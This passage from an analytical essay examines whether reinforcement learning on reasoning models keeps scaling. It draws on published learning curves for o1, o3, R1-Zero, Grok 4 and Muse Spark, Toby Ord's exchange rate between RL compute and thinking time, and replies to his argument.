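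Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) is more useful here because it reports pass@16 as well as pass@1. Both rose log-linearly during RL, which Meta takes as evidence that the model became more reliable without losing variety in its reasoning. But both curves come from the training problems. For problems outside the training set, Meta reports a smooth rise in accuracy but no pass@16.

The rise in pass@16 is evidence against a severe collapse of variety. It is weaker evidence of new abilities, because 16 attempts are too few to reveal what the starting model could already do. If RL raises a problem's success rate from 1% to 10%, pass@16 on that problem goes from 15% to 81%, although the model could solve it before training. In the run that Yue and colleagues tracked, pass@1 on the training problems rose steeply while pass@256 fell slightly.

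Meta also measured RL compute in steps, but the compute per step changed during training. The reward penalized long thinking. On AIME, Muse Spark first improved by thinking longer, then reasoned in far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its reasoning again as scores rose further. Gains that are linear in steps may therefore not be linear in FLOPs or GPU-hours.

| Model | Horizontal axis | Score | Problems | Pretrained model |
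|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | training compute, 100-fold range | pass@1 | AIME | presumably fixed |
| o1 and o3 | probably RL compute, 10,000-fold range | accuracy | AIME | not stated whether shared |
| R1-Zero | steps | pass@1 and majority vote of 16 | AIME 2024 | fixed (DeepSeek-V3-Base) |
| Grok 4 | compute | pass@1, with and without tools | Humanity's Last Exam | not stated |
| Muse Spark | steps | pass@1 and pass@16 | training problems | presumably fixed |
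| Muse Spark | steps | accuracy | held-out problems | presumably fixed |

None of these companies reported that its curve had flattened, but they chose which curves to publish and were unlikely to show a plateau in a launch announcement.

### Ord's estimate of what RL compute buys

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), compared the slopes of the lines for RL compute and thinking time in OpenAI's plots. He argued from this comparison that RL will soon become too expensive to scale, whether or not it has a ceiling.

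| What increased | Increase | AIME score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL compute, o1 | 100-fold | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| RL compute, o1 and o3 | 10,000-fold | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |
| Thinking time, o1 | 100-fold | 20% to 80% | 30 |

A tenfold increase in RL compute raises scores by about half as many points as a tenfold increase in thinking time, so it gives about the same gain as tripling the thinking time. Ord found the same relationship when he compared o1 with o3 at different answer lengths. He found it again between o3 and GPT-5, but that comparison is weak evidence because he had to assume that GPT-5 used ten times as much RL compute as o3.

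He then converted this into generations of GPT models, each of which used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. According to two earlier estimates, a 100-fold increase in training compute helps about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in thinking time. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking does, matching the gain from one GPT generation takes a 1,000,000-fold increase in RL compute.

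Early increases in RL added little to total training compute because RL started from almost nothing. In Ord's illustration, if o1's RL brought its total training compute to 1.01 times the pretraining compute, ten times as much RL would bring it to only 1.1 times. Once RL matches pretraining, as xAI's launch chart suggested for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected scaling RL by 10 or 100 times to produce one or two more jumps in reasoning beyond GPT-5, after which further gains would require much larger increases in total compute.

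The slopes are well supported for AIME, but Ord's estimate that matching a GPT generation would take a million-fold increase in RL compute is fragile because it multiplies two rough conversions. One of the estimates behind the second conversion comes from models that play board games. A critic of the argument guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining for the same gain, whereas Ord's figures imply 3 times as many. If that guess is right, matching a GPT generation would take a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase, which is still expensive but at least 100 times smaller than Ord's estimate.

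### Replies to Ord

Other critics objected to treating RL and thinking time as interchangeable. Extra thinking time eventually stops improving any given model's performance, and they argued that RL raises the level at which this happens. If so, Grok 4's pretrained model could not match the finished Grok 4 however long it thought, and an exchange rate measured where RL and thinking time both still help would understate the value of RL.

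Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning productive and considered this its main benefit. His example was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 and the reasoning model 3.7, which was probably built from 3.6. At equal answer lengths, 3.7 was only slightly better, and most of its advantage came from using about 30 times as many tokens. He added that developers pay for those tokens every time someone uses the model but pay for training only once.

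The published plots can't settle whether RL raised the score a model can reach or only reduced the tokens it needs. If scores rise in a straight line by 30 points for each tenfold increase in thinking time, needing a third of the tokens for the same score looks the same as scoring 14 points higher at every length. The two can be distinguished only at lengths where the older model has stopped improving. OpenAI reported that o3's performance keeps climbing if it thinks for longer, which shows that o3 had not reached its plateau but not how that plateau compares with o1's.

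Even a clearly higher plateau could come from reweighting behaviors the pretrained model already had. A pretrained model that seldom checks its work gains little from extra tokens because it tends to finish early or repeat itself. If RL makes checking common, extra thinking keeps helping for longer, and the plateau rises even though the model has learned no new way of answering.

A different reply concerns the cause of the shallow slope. Ord had linked it to the small amount of information that RL gets from each unit of compute. A critic pointed out that a constant inefficiency moves a line sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope, and Ord accepted this. Growing rollouts can change the slope. DeepSeek's plot shows average answer length rising roughly in proportion to the number of steps, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over the first 8,000 steps. If each step costs compute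 in proportion to its number n, total compute C grows as n², so

log n = ½ · log C

If rollouts lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps, a score that gains 30 points with every tenfold increase in steps gains only 15 with every tenfold increase in compute. Longer rollouts could therefore explain a halved slope. Developers can limit rollout growth, as Meta did with its penalty, but they may lose accuracy if the length limit is too tight.

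Newer results also weaken the idea that RL has one slope. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, models with more pretraining gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute, so a line measured on o1 need not apply to a model with better pretraining. Changes to the training recipe can also save compute. Khatri and colleagues sent each updated version of the model straight to the processors generating the rollouts, which cut idle time and reached about the same asymptote with less compute. xAI claims a sixfold gain in compute efficiency from its own changes. Such a gain would shift the whole line sideways, adding about 12 points at equal compute on Ord's slope. But each improvement shifts the line only once, while Ord's argument concerns the cost of every further tenfold increase.

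Meta published Muse Spark's log-linear curves after Ord's analysis, and they have the shape he assumed. They cannot be used to check his exchange rate, because Meta plotted steps rather than compute.

Gains can also slow without a capability ceiling, because growth in compute slows. Epoch AI notes that RL compute could grow tenfold every few months only while it was a small part of total training compute. After that, RL compute can grow no faster than the total, which was increasing about fourfold a year. At 15 points per tenfold increase, tenfold growth every four months adds 45 points a year until scores approach the test's maximum, while fourfold growth a year adds about 9. A plot of scores against release dates would show a sharp slowdown, even though the relation between compute and score had not changed.

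### Why comparisons between releases are weak evidence

Rising scores from one release to the next are just as hard to interpret, because developers change several things at once. OpenAI gave o3 more RL compute, but also longer thinking, training with tools and the ability to reason about images. The model scored 98.4% on AIME 2025 with a Python interpreter, and OpenAI warned against comparing such results with those of models without tools.

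For Grok 4, xAI expanded its checkable training problems from mainly mathematics and programming to many more fields. According to the trade magazine R&D World, Elon Musk, who leads xAI, said Grok 4 received 100 times as much training as Grok 2. Much of the first tenfold increase, from Grok 2 to Grok 3, went into pretraining, so comparing Grok 2 with Grok 4 can't isolate the effect of RL.

Meta rebuilt its pretraining before it trained Muse Spark. It estimates that the new recipe can match its earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Muse Spark would therefore probably have beaten Maverick even with identical RL.

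Fine-tuning on another model's reasoning can also substitute for RL compute. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, over 90 steps. The model had been fine-tuned on reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini, and it still did well on benchmarks. A strong score is therefore weak evidence of how much RL a model has had, and even weaker evidence of how much RL improved it.

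### Sampling the starting model

None of these learning curves comes with pass@k for the starting model at large k, which would show whether RL had passed the sampling ceiling. OpenAI came closest by reporting that GPT-4o, an earlier model, solved 9.3% of AIME 2024 problems in one attempt and 13.4% by majority vote over 64 attempts. But OpenAI did not identify GPT-4o as o1's starting model, and a majority vote can understate what a model is able to solve. If 10 of 64 answers are correct and 20 agree on the same wrong number, the majority vote is wrong, but the problem counts as solved under pass@64. When Yue and colleagues sampled Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, many times on each AIME 2024 problem, it solved most of them at least once, some perhaps by luck.

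OpenAI sampled its trained models heavily. o1 scored 93% when a scoring model picked the best of 1,000 answers to each problem, so its pass@1000 must be at least that high. A version of o1 with further training in programming scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no method for choosing among them, it would have scored 362. Both results show how much a model can solve beyond its usual score, but both models had already been through RL.

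In the closest published comparison, Wu and colleagues tested NVIDIA's small model before and after its 3,000 steps of RL. A similar test for R1-Zero would have taken little compute. Sampling DeepSeek-V3-Base 1,024 times on each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems takes 30,720 rollouts, as many as R1-Zero's training run used in 60 of its 10,400 steps. Programming problems would make an even better test because lucky guesses are rare.
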